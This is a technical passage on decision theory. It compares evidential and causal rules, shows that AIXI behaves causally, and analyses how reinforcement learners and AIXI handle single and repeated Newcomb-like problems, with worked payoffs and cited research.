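where $u(e)$ is the worth of the next percept and $V^\pi(hae)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from then on. After the last cycle the value is zero. The rules differ only in $p(e)$, the probability that they give to the next percept.

| Rule | Probability of the next percept | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e\mid h,a)$ | $\mu(s\mid h,a)$ |
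| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e\mid h,a,\pi)$ | $\mu(s\mid h,a,\pi)$ |
| Causal | $\mu(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))$ | $\mu(s\mid h)$ |

The action-evidential rule treats the next action as evidence about the hidden state. The policy-evidential rule treats the agent's whole future policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. The causal rule uses the do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ represents setting the action from outside and ignoring whatever would normally have produced it, so the action is not evidence about the hidden state.

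The causal rule might seem to split in the same way, into one version that sets the next action and another that sets every future action. Everitt and colleagues prove that the two versions give the same probabilities. Setting a future action deletes its factor $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)$, and only that factor could have made the action evidence about $s$. What remains for the next percept and all the later ones is

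$$\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)\times(\text{the probabilities of the later percepts})$$

The later probabilities sum to 1 over everything that might happen, so they drop out and the forecast for the next percept stays the same. An evidential agent keeps the factors for its future actions, which do not cancel because they vary with $s$.

### The three rules in Newcomb's problem

Everitt and colleagues model Newcomb's problem with two hidden states, full and empty, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The predictor has an error rate of 1 per cent. In the model this means that an agent takes one box with probability 0.99 if the opaque box is full, and with probability 0.01 if it is empty. The influence formally runs from the box to the choice, which is a way of representing that both depend on the same facts about the agent. Bayes' rule then gives

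$$\mu(\text{full}\mid\text{one box})=\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.01}=0.99$$

and, by the same calculation, a probability of 0.01 for a full box given that the agent takes both. The agent acts only once, so the two evidential rules agree, and their values are the ones already calculated for EDT.

| Rule | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000 |

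The causal agent's estimate of $501,000 is also much too high. If it knew that it always takes both boxes, it would be 99 per cent sure that the opaque box was empty and would value taking both at $11,000. It would still take both, because taking only the opaque box would be worth $10,000. (One line of the paper's appendix gives the $501,000 as $500,500, but its later tables have the correct figure.)

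### Contracts, looking and kittens

Everitt and colleagues wrote code for the three rules and ran them on five problems, with these results:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
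| Kitten | Don't stroke | Don't stroke | Stroke |
| Kitten with a doctor | Doctor, don't stroke | No doctor, don't stroke | Doctor, stroke |

In the second problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The $2,000 is more than the $1,000 in the clear box, so an agent that signs will take one box, and the predictor, expecting this, fills the opaque box. Signing is therefore worth $700,000. The causal agent values refusing at $501,000, so it signs, and it would pay up to $499,000 for the contract. Both evidential agents expect $990,000 without a contract, so they wouldn't pay more than $10,000 for one. The causal agent signs only if it can do so before the prediction, because after that its signature can't affect the contents of the box.

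In the third problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. All of these agents take both boxes once they know the contents, because doing so adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque box. The causal agent would take both anyway, so it is indifferent to looking. For the action-evidential agent, looking and then taking both is worth $501,000, while taking only the opaque box without looking is worth $990,000. It would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid seeing the contents, even though looking is free.

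The policy-evidential agent values a second plan at $990,000, which is to look and then take one box whatever it sees. It can't adopt this plan because it would change its mind after looking. The time consistency requirement also rules out a stranger plan, in which the agent intends to do something very improbable whenever it rains, so that its own policy becomes evidence against rain. If it did rain, the improbable action usually wouldn't be the best one, so the agent wouldn't take it.

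The fourth problem adds numbers to the kitten case from the introduction. Stroking the kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half of all agents have the parasite. An infected agent strokes the kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. The evidential value is −7 for stroking and −2 for refraining, because the probability of infection is 0.8 given stroking and 0.2 given refraining. The causal agent keeps the probability at 0.5 for both actions, which gives −4 for stroking and −5 for refraining. Some evidentialists have tried to avoid EDT's recommendation to refrain in cases like this. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* mentions attempts to bring EDT closer to causal intuitions, and Soares and Fallenstein cite Ellery Eells's argument that an agent with enough knowledge of itself usually has no reason to choose an action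 for the evidence it provides.

In the last problem, the two evidential rules lead to different choices. The agent first decides whether to pay 4 for a doctor who removes the parasite. If it stays away, it always meets a kitten if it is healthy, and does so with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Since illness lowers utility by 10, the doctor is worth the fee if the chance of falling ill is above 40 per cent. The action-evidential agent puts this chance at 43 per cent and goes. The policy-evidential agent reasons at the start that it would not stroke a kitten and takes this as evidence of good health, even though it may never meet one. It puts the chance at 35 per cent and stays away. The causal agent values staying away at −4.4, which is worse than the −4 for seeing the doctor, so it pays the fee.

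### Why neither theory is final

Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by whether the agent gets the most utility. By this test, an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and should stroke the kitten. The causal rule falls short in the Newcomb cases, and the evidential rules fall short in the kitten cases. In the version with looking, none of the rules produces the best behaviour, which is to be indifferent to looking and still take one box. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT can be the final answer.

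A causal theorist can reject this test and say that the two-boxer was never offered the million. Soares and Fallenstein give an example against EDT that doesn't rely on Newcomb's problem. An agent that invests in a company thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message demanding $100 million if and only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this procedure. For an agent that has received it, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so EDT pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. On average, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million, and one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

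Everitt and colleagues also reject both theories because neither kind of agent models the world as containing the agent itself. If an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own source code, the two moves must match as a matter of logic. A causal graph leaves out this connection because the connection is not causal. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a richer kind of graph, which also represents the rules that produce each variable, to describe causal, evidential and functional decision theory.

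### AIXI's formula has the causal form

In AIXI, the unknown program plays the part of the hidden state. Let $w_q(h)$ be the weight of program $q$ after the history $h$. This is zero if the program conflicts with the history. Otherwise it is $2^{-\ell(q)}$ divided by the total weight of the surviving programs. AIXI's probability for the next percept is the total weight of the programs that print it:

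$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_q w_q(h)\,\big[q\text{ prints }e\text{ after }h\text{ and }a\big]$$

The square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Written out over the hidden state, the causal rule is

$$\mu(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)$$

The two sums match term by term, with $w_q(h)$ in place of $\mu(s\mid h)$ and the bracket in place of the world's response. An evidential version of AIXI would need weights $w_q(h,a)$ that change with the action under consideration. Hutter's definition excludes such weights because a program must print everything in $h$ before it reads $a$, so whether the program fits the history cannot depend on $a$.

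The match also holds over many cycles. If we multiply AIXI's probabilities for a sequence of percepts, each cycle's denominator cancels the previous cycle's numerator, leaving the weight of all programs that print the whole sequence divided by the weight of all programs that fit $h$. The numerator is the last sum in Hutter's formula, and the denominator doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every action. The equality is exact only if no program stops early. As a numerical check, when full and empty programs have equal weight, AIXI's values match the causal row above.

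In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also describe AIXI's mixture as explicitly causal. They contrast it with a variant that predicts actions and percepts together, which they call a kind of action-evidential theory. Unlike the weights in AIXI's mixture, this variant's weights depend on the current action.

Everitt and colleagues' causal agent ignores what its next action indicates about the hidden state, but unlike AIXI, it treats its past actions as evidence about that state, because $\mu(s\mid h)$ includes a factor $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)$ for each one. After stroking the kitten, it raises its probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.8. AIXI's weights contain no such factors, so if programs in which it is infected and programs in which it is healthy had equal weight before it stroked the kitten, they have equal weight afterwards.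 If both agents were then offered a cure at a price of 6, the causal agent would pay to avoid an expected loss of 8, and AIXI would refuse because it expects a loss of only 5.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that the causal agent is wrong to treat its own actions as it does. CDT ignores what an option indicates while the agent is choosing, but that information affects the agent's later decisions, and Ahmed says that a series of choices can exploit this to guarantee a loss. AIXI avoids the inconsistency by ignoring the information at both times. The drawback is that an observer who saw AIXI stroke the kitten might know more about AIXI's health than AIXI does.

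AIXI differs less from EDT than the formulas make it appear. An evidential rule needs beliefs about the agent's own actions, and AIXI has none. The simplest way to add them is to give all actions equal probability in every situation, whichever program is true. An action is then no evidence about the program, and all three of Everitt and colleagues' rules make the same choice as AIXI. Calling AIXI causal therefore means that it never treats its own action as evidence about which program is true.

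### Moving the uncertainty out of the hidden state

Everitt and colleagues show that the causal rule depends on how the modeller defines the hidden states. Any model with several hidden states can be turned into a model with one, without changing the probabilities of actions and percepts. The evidential rules use only those probabilities, so they give the same results in both models, but the causal rule may not. With a single hidden state, an action can't provide evidence about which state is the true one, so the causal agent makes the same choice as the action-evidential agent.

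If a modeller merges the hidden states "full" and "empty" in Newcomb's problem into one, one-boxing produces the million 99 per cent of the time and two-boxing produces it 1 per cent of the time. The causal expected value is then $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the causal agent takes one box. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how a modeller should decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state and which in the world's random responses.

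Decision theorists know this issue as the choice of states. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the states in a decision problem should be independent of the acts, but CDT requires causal independence and EDT requires probabilistic independence. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is full" is causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. "The prediction is correct" has a probability of 99 per cent whatever the agent does, so it is probabilistically independent of the choice. It is not causally independent, because once the money is in place, the agent's choice determines whether it is true.

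AIXI's programs can divide the possibilities in either way. Full and empty programs correspond to the states "full" and "empty". Linked programs correspond to "the prediction is correct", and reversed programs to "the prediction is wrong". AIXI applies the same formula to all of them:

| Where AIXI's weight lies | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% full, 50% empty | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
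| 99% linked, 1% reversed | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the second row also shows how AIXI represents the merged model. Another mixture, with 98 per cent linked, 1 per cent full and 1 per cent empty, gives the same outcome probabilities for each action. AIXI values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000 under either mixture, so it doesn't matter which one it uses.

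In Everitt and colleagues' model, a person chooses what goes into the hidden state, whereas in AIXI this depends on program length, through the Solomonoff prior. Program length depends partly on the choice of universal machine, which can also permanently impair AIXI in other settings. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI never converges to acting optimally under some universal priors.

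A strict causal decision theorist would reject all linked programs, because the choice does not cause what was already in the box. But programs do not mark which dependences are causal, so AIXI treats every change in a program's output as an effect of its action. AIXI therefore uses CDT's formula without CDT's restriction on what counts as an effect.

AIXI can also give another decision theory's answers without adopting that theory. Suppose it spends a long time answering written decision problems, and an examiner rewards it whenever it gives EDT's answer. AIXI will learn programs that compute the reward from each question and answer, and will then give EDT's answers to new questions. It still follows its own rule, and gives these answers because they cause the examiner to reward it.

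### How AIXI would handle the other problems

If AIXI gives equal weight to full and empty programs and none to linked ones, it behaves like the causal agent in the variants of Newcomb's problem. It is indifferent to looking into the box, and it signs the $300,000 contract because even an ordinary physical program reads the signature before it fills the box. If AIXI gives all its weight to linked programs, it refuses the contract and avoids looking. Looking forces a linked program to fix the contents before the choice, as a transparent box would. If half of these programs then show a full box, the expected payoff is $501,000 for looking and $1,000,000 for keeping the box closed.

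The kitten problem also has linked programs, in which AIXI is infected if it strokes the kitten and healthy if it doesn't. If these have weight $c$ and the reversed programs have weight $d$, stroking is better by $1-10(c-d)$, so AIXI strokes the kitten as long as $c-d$ is below 10 per cent. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box when $c-d$ is above 0.1 per cent. An AIXI agent with a difference of 1 per cent in both problems would take one box and stroke the kitten, which are the winning choices by Everitt and colleagues' test.

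This success depends on the particular payoffs. If the parasite were a thousand times worse, AIXI would refuse to stroke the kitten at any difference above 0.01 per cent. For the researcher's message about the scandal, linked programs are those in which the scandal exists if the agent refuses and doesn't if it pays. Reversed programs are excluded because they conflict with the message. Paying saves $150 million in linked programs but costs $100 million in every program, so AIXI pays only if linked programs have more than two thirds of the weight. If there were only one linked program and one unlinked program, the linked one would have to be at least two bits shorter for AIXI to pay. AIXI is therefore much less likely to make EDT's mistake here than in a problem where the linked outcome is a thousand times larger than what the agent gives up.

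Soares and Fallenstein describe another kind of blackmail, in which linked programs make no difference. A researcher who can predict the agent considers releasing a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day, but releases it only if the agent will almost certainly pay. When AIXI has to decide, it has seen proof of the virus, and every program still consistent with its observations has output that proof. Paying costs less than refusing, so AIXI pays, as a CDT agent would, and a researcher who foresees this releases the virus. A policy of refusing would have prevented the attack, but AIXI's programs receive only its actions, so none of them can make the researcher's decision depend on what AIXI would have done after a message it never received.

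## What changes when the problem is repeated?

When Newcomb's problem is repeated many times, a reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards by trial and error) will come to take one box if it tries both choices and the predictor forecasts each choice correctly, because one-boxing earns more. It won't learn this if it never tries one-boxing, and it may not if the predictor knows only how probable each choice is. Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner will come to one-box is therefore too broad. Some commenters expect the same of AIXI.

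In the repeated game, Omega sets out two new boxes each round and fills the opaque one or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. The agent then sees what it has won, so it now has evidence from its own play about how its choices relate to the money, and it can use that evidence in later rounds.

### A predictor that forecasts every choice

Suppose that Omega forecasts every choice correctly. An agent that always takes both boxes will find the opaque box empty every time. Two simple hypotheses fit this experience:

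| Hypothesis | Reward for one box | Reward for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is always empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The opaque box follows the agent's choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both hypotheses predict $1,000 for taking both boxes, so no number of further two-boxing rounds would change their relative weights, and the agent can distinguish between them only by one-boxing.

Some learners never discover that taking one box earns more. For example, a learner might record the average reward from each action, start both averages at zero and always repeat the action with the higher average. If it takes both boxes in the first round, that average becomes $1,000 while the other stays at zero, so it takes both boxes in every later round. If it had started by taking one box, it would have won $1 million in every round.

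Practical learners avoid this by exploring, or sometimes taking an action that doesn't currently look best. A learner that explores in a random 1 per cent of rounds will try one-boxing after about 100 rounds, win the million and switch to one-boxing. Kosoy's claim is correct here, provided that Omega also foresees the random choices. She accepts that perfect prediction is possible only if the agent doesn't randomise or the predictor has access to the agent's random numbers.

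### When one-boxing is worth a try

A Bayesian planner such as AIXI explores only when it expects the trial to pay for itself. Suppose that it considers only the two hypotheses in the table, with weight $c$ on "follows the choice" and $1-c$ on "always empty", and that $m$ rounds remain, including this one. If it never tries one-boxing, it earns $1,000 in each round. If it tries now, it either wins the million in every remaining round or loses $1,000 once and goes back to taking both boxes. The trial is worthwhile when

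$$1{,}000{,}000\,m\,c + 1{,}000\,(m-1)(1-c) \;>\; 1{,}000\,m$$

which simplifies to

$$c > \frac{1}{999m+1}$$

With one round left, this is the 0.1 per cent threshold for a single game. With more rounds, the weight that the planner needs is roughly 1 in $1{,}000m$. If one "always empty" program competes with one longer program that links the contents to the choice, the longest linked program that still gets a trial is:

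| Rounds left | Weight needed on "follows the choice" | Longest linked program that gets a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 bits longer than its rival |
| 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 16 bits longer |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 23 bits longer |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in a billion | 29 bits longer |

Each time the number of rounds doubles, a program can be one bit longer relative to its rival and still get a trial. A program 100 bits longer than its rival would get a trial only if about $1.3\times10^{27}$ rounds remained. The same formula applies to a planner that has no last round but discounts later rewards. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the threshold is exactly the same as for 100 rounds.

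Under these two hypotheses, the planner tries one-boxing in the first round or not at all. Each round of delay costs it $999,000c$ dollars on average. Two-boxing leaves $c$ unchanged and uses up a round, so a trial that isn't worthwhile now will be even less worthwhile later.

An agent that starts by one-boxing can't tell whether the box is always full or follows the choice, because both hypotheses predict a million dollars. Taking both boxes once would settle it. That trial costs $999,000 if the box follows the choice, and gains $1,000 in every remaining round if the box is always full. If the agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight, the trial is worthwhile when at least 1,000 rounds remain.

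Once the agent has tried both actions, "always empty" and "always full" are both false. A program that fixes the contents independently of the choice must then include a schedule of full and empty boxes that happens to match the agent's past choices. If those choices follow no pattern, the schedule adds about one bit to the program's length per round, so a hundred such rounds would offset a linked program's extra 100 bits. In a single game, no amount of prior observation can offset them.

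### Why AIXI might never try

The threshold assumes that a failed trial costs only $1,000. AIXI's programs also include worlds in which one mistake is permanent. Suppose that a third hypothesis, with weight $h$, predicts the usual $1,000 for two-boxing, but no reward ever again after the agent first takes one box. If $e$ is the weight on "always empty", a trial is now worthwhile when

$$999c > h + \frac{e}{m}$$

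More rounds reduce the last term but not $h$, so however long the game is, AIXI won't try one-boxing unless $c$ is greater than about a thousandth of $h$. Two-boxing doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses, since both predict the same $1,000. If each hypothesis has a single program, the linked one can be at most nine bits longer than the punishing one for AIXI to try one-boxing, the same margin as in a single game.

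On an ordinary universal machine, "one-boxing stops all rewards" is probably not much shorter to write than "one-boxing fills the box", so AIXI would pass this test. But Hutter's definition allows any universal machine, and Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how to build one on which AIXI fails. The resulting prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, can keep AIXI following any computable policy, as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than some small amount $\varepsilon$.

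The construction starts with an ordinary mixture of environments. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like this mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The added environment gets weight $1/2$ and the ordinary mixture gets $\varepsilon/2$. Since the two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, the added environment keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the total weight, however much the agent observes.

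Applied to Newcomb's problem, the policy is "always take both boxes". Leike and Hutter require rewards between 0 and 1, so we divide every payoff by $1,001,000. Two-boxing then earns about 0.001 per round and one-boxing about 0.999. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.0005. The added environment has 99.95 per cent of the weight, so AIXI values a deviation at no more than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < 0.0005$$

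This would be true even if the ordinary mixture assigned probability 1 to one-boxing earning the maximum forever. AIXI values two-boxing at about 0.001, so it keeps taking both boxes and misses out on a thousand times as much money.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The distortion can also be small. By their bound, when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0005, the rigged machine needs about 11 extra bits to run any program of the original machine.

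The usual optimality results for AIXI don't show that two-boxing for a lifetime is a mistake. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence only if the measure uses AIXI's own universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different machine. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among the computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some.

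AIXI's forecasts converge on the truth only for the policy it follows, so its beliefs about untried actions may stay wrong indefinitely. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions one option, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Exploration is risky in worlds where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter note that the agent BayesExp, which explores enough to overcome any universal prior, has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

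### A predictor that knows only the probabilities

An agent that randomises creates a different problem. Suppose that the agent takes one box with probability $p$, and that Omega knows $p$ but not the outcome of the random draw. Unlike Nozick's predictor, Omega doesn't penalise random choices, and it fills the opaque box with probability $p$. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever action the agent draws, so the average rewards are

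$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$$

At any fixed $p$, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, and the agent will see this in its records. But its average payoff over both actions is $1{,}000 + 999{,}000p$, which is highest when the agent always takes one box ($p = 1$).

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Overall average |
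|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 |

A learner that gradually shifts towards the action with the better record moves down this table. At each step it correctly observes that two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, but each shift towards two-boxing lowers the reward from both actions.

AIXI doesn't randomise, so its $p$ is always 0 or 1, and a predictor that knows its probabilities also knows its choice. Random exploration would lead an agent that never tries one-boxing to try it, but this predictor would then know only the probabilities, so the contents of the box might not match the agent's choice.

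Kosoy says that an agent would find it difficult to discover from experience that a predictor is predicting its probabilities, and that a hypothesis describing such a predictor would be relatively complex. Her claim about all reinforcement learners therefore depends on the predictor responding to the choice itself.

### What value-based learners converge to

In the 2021 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study the general case of predictors that forecast the probabilities of an agent's actions. In their model, the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on its current state and action. They say that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the action itself, and that standard reinforcement learning can already represent this. They consider their own version more realistic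 for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

A self-driving car is an everyday example. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which, the records would probably favour careful driving. But if people knew that such cars were always careful, they might cut them off more often. The random trial would then give the wrong estimate of what a consistently careful car would experience, just as random one-boxing gives the wrong estimate of what a consistent one-boxer would earn.

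Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the future reward from each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is a best action when that policy is the one predicted. The proof assumes that the learner eventually stops taking actions it rates as inferior, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other action were better under the final policy, the learner would therefore come to rate it higher and switch to it.

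In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes, the opaque box can hold 10 and the clear box holds 5. If the learner one-boxes with probability $p$, one-boxing earns $10p$ on average and two-boxing earns $10p+5$. Two-boxing therefore earns 5 more whatever $p$ is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, which earns 5 per round. The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 per round, but the learner cannot settle on it.

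A softmax learner shows how the drift happens. It chooses better-rated actions more often, and a lower "temperature" strengthens that preference. If its estimates keep up with its policy, it always rates two-boxing 5 higher than one-boxing. At a temperature of 5, it takes one box 27 per cent of the time and earns about 6.3 per round; at a temperature of 1, the figures are 0.7 per cent and about 5.03. The probability of one-boxing falls to zero as the temperature does.

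The theorem relies on continued exploration. If the learner may stop trying some actions, Bell and colleagues prove only the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so a learner that stopped exploring early could keep taking one box. It would earn more because it never learned that two-boxing pays better under its current policy.

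A ratifiable policy can be the best one available. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicts the agent will be. In Bell and colleagues' version, the only ratifiable policy is also the best, and it chooses each city half the time. Other problems have several ratifiable policies, and some are worse than others. Suppose two players with the same policy each earn 2 if both choose "a", 1 if both choose "b" and nothing otherwise. Always choosing "b" is ratifiable, and a learner may settle on it even though it earns half as much as always choosing "a".

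### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but some learners still can't reach one. An epsilon-greedy learner takes its top-rated action except in a small share of rounds, when it explores at random. In Death in Damascus, its policy never converges because it can't settle on choosing each city half the time. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often. A softmax learner near this policy tends to move away from it, and they prove that if the learner's temperature falls slowly enough, its policy almost surely never converges.

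Bell and colleagues also simulated a version in which death in Aleppo is less bad than death in Damascus. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They ran a softmax learner at least 20,000 times for each rate of cooling, with 5,000 rounds per run, and it reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly. In another simulation, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same probabilities as its own, where a win was worth 1 and a loss −10. In five epsilon-greedy runs with 1 per cent exploration, the learner kept changing its favourite action, in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that it never settles in this game, but they couldn't prove it.

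A learner whose policy never settles may still take each action in a stable share of rounds. For learners that mostly take one action at any given time, Bell and colleagues prove that all actions with a lasting share must earn the same reward when taken constantly. Constant one-boxing earns 10 and constant two-boxing earns 5, so if the shares settle, such a learner must end up one-boxing in nearly every round or two-boxing in nearly every round.

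Their conditions don't rule out the first outcome, and an epsilon-greedy learner that averages all its past rewards could reach it. Suppose it has mostly taken one box, so its estimate for one-boxing is close to 10. When it explores two-boxing, the opaque box is nearly always full, so the learner usually earns 15. These trials eventually raise its estimate for two-boxing above 10, and it switches. The predictor now leaves the box empty, the learner earns only 5, and its estimate for two-boxing soon falls below 10 again. It then returns to one-boxing until further trials raise that estimate and the cycle repeats.

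To keep the average for two-boxing near 10, the learner needs about one deliberate round at 5 for each exploratory round at 15. With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, it needs only one deliberate round for every 999 exploratory ones. As exploration becomes rarer, the share of rounds spent two-boxing shrinks toward zero. The same learner can settle on two-boxing if its early attempts at one-boxing went badly, because the box will be empty when it tries again. The outcome therefore depends on how the learner updates its policy and on its early luck, as well as on which choice pays more.

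### Learning from what has worked

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision*, argues that an agent facing Newcomb-like problems comes to follow EDT if it chooses whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. This rule is often called the law of effect. The average past reward after an action approaches EDT's value for that action, so the agent takes one box if the predictor forecasts each actual choice with 99 per cent accuracy.

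This appears to conflict with Bell and colleagues' theorem. The difference lies in which past rounds the learner compares. Suppose that an agent spends 500 rounds one-boxing with a probability of 90 per cent, then 500 rounds with a probability of 10 per cent, and that the predictor knows these probabilities but not the draws. The expected results are:

| Rounds | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
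|---|---|---|
| First 500 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Last 500 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| All 1,000 | $820,000 | $181,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each half, but one-boxing pays $639,000 more overall. Most of the one-boxing happened in the first half, when the box was usually full, so in the combined record, taking one box is evidence that the agent was following the better policy. Within either half, the policy is fixed, so the action adds no further evidence.

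An EDT agent that knows its own $p$ would compare rounds with that same $p$ and take both boxes. This resembles Eells's defence of EDT, which relies on the agent's self-knowledge. Earlier writers used models of step-by-step deliberation to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger argues that the defence works for some forms of deliberation, though he describes his proposal as modest.

The learner can avoid the problem by choosing between whole policies. For example, it could always take one box for 100 rounds, always take both for the next 100, and compare the totals. Against the predictor of probabilities, it would earn $100 million in the first block and $100,000 in the second. Bell and colleagues note that most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems assigns values to policies in this way and finds that the agent converges to the option with the highest evidential value. They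 also point to research on learning a function that predicts the reward from any policy, but say it is still unclear whether this is practical.

A recent experiment also rates policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small quasi-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the clear one. The predictor reads the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing and has an accuracy $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. The expected reward is

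$$10\big[\alpha p + (1-\alpha)(1-p)\big] + (1-p)$$

Each unit of $p$ adds $20\alpha - 11$ to expected earnings per round, so one-boxing is best when the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 55 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, for example, a constant one-boxer earns an average of $9 per round and a constant two-boxer earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 55 per cent and both boxes when it was below.

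Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and say that it has nothing to learn in this test, so its success isn't evidence that a learner will discover one-boxing. The agent succeeds because it calculates the reward from each value of $p$, including the effect of $p$ on the forecast. A Bayesian agent with the same information could make the same calculation.

### Is a repeated game still Newcomb's problem?

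Many people object that repetition replaces Newcomb's problem with an easier one. In the original, the agent chooses once and can't affect any forecast. In a repeated game, a choice may affect what the predictor does in later rounds, which gives even a causal decision-maker a reason to take one box.

The objection is correct about predictors that learn from past choices. Suppose Omega fills the box exactly when the agent took one box in the previous round. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and causes a gain of $1,000,000 in the next round. CDT recommends it in every round except the last, as long as the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy accepts that an agent that cares less about the future should take both boxes. She is mainly interested in agents that care about the distant future, since others have no time to learn.

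If the predictor instead examines the agent afresh in each round, earlier choices have no influence on later boxes. A CDT agent that knows this takes both boxes every time. Over a million rounds it earns a billion dollars, while a one-boxer earns a trillion, but in each round taking both boxes still earns the CDT agent $1,000 more than taking one would have. Repetition alone therefore doesn't remove the original disagreement. The learner that takes one box does so because no one told it how the boxes work. It has found that one-boxing is followed by a million dollars and treats the money as an effect of the choice.

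To a causal decision theorist, this learner has a false belief about causes. Kosoy replies that a type of model is meaningful only together with a method for learning models of that type. Decision theorists usually give the agent a finished model, such as a causal graph, and ask how it should choose. A realistic agent would have to learn that Omega is reliable, normally from a series of encounters, and its model would describe which rewards follow which actions. In her view, "causes" in such a model needn't match physical causes.

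Her reply argues persuasively that the agent's confidence in Omega needs a source, but that source doesn't have to be the agent's own games. As in the single-play version, AIXI can learn that Omega is reliable by watching a thousand other players. Watching them doesn't change the relative weights of linked and unlinked programs, but playing its own trials does. Two AIXI agents could therefore be equally sure that Omega forecasts correctly and still choose differently, if only one of them has seen what its own boxes contain after each choice.

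CDT and AIXI agents differ most clearly in the last round of a long game. The choice can't affect any later forecast, and Omega has already filled the box or left it empty, so a CDT agent that knows the rules takes both boxes. An AIXI agent that has tried both actions many times puts nearly all its weight on programs in which the box's contents depend on its choice, so it takes one box in this round too.

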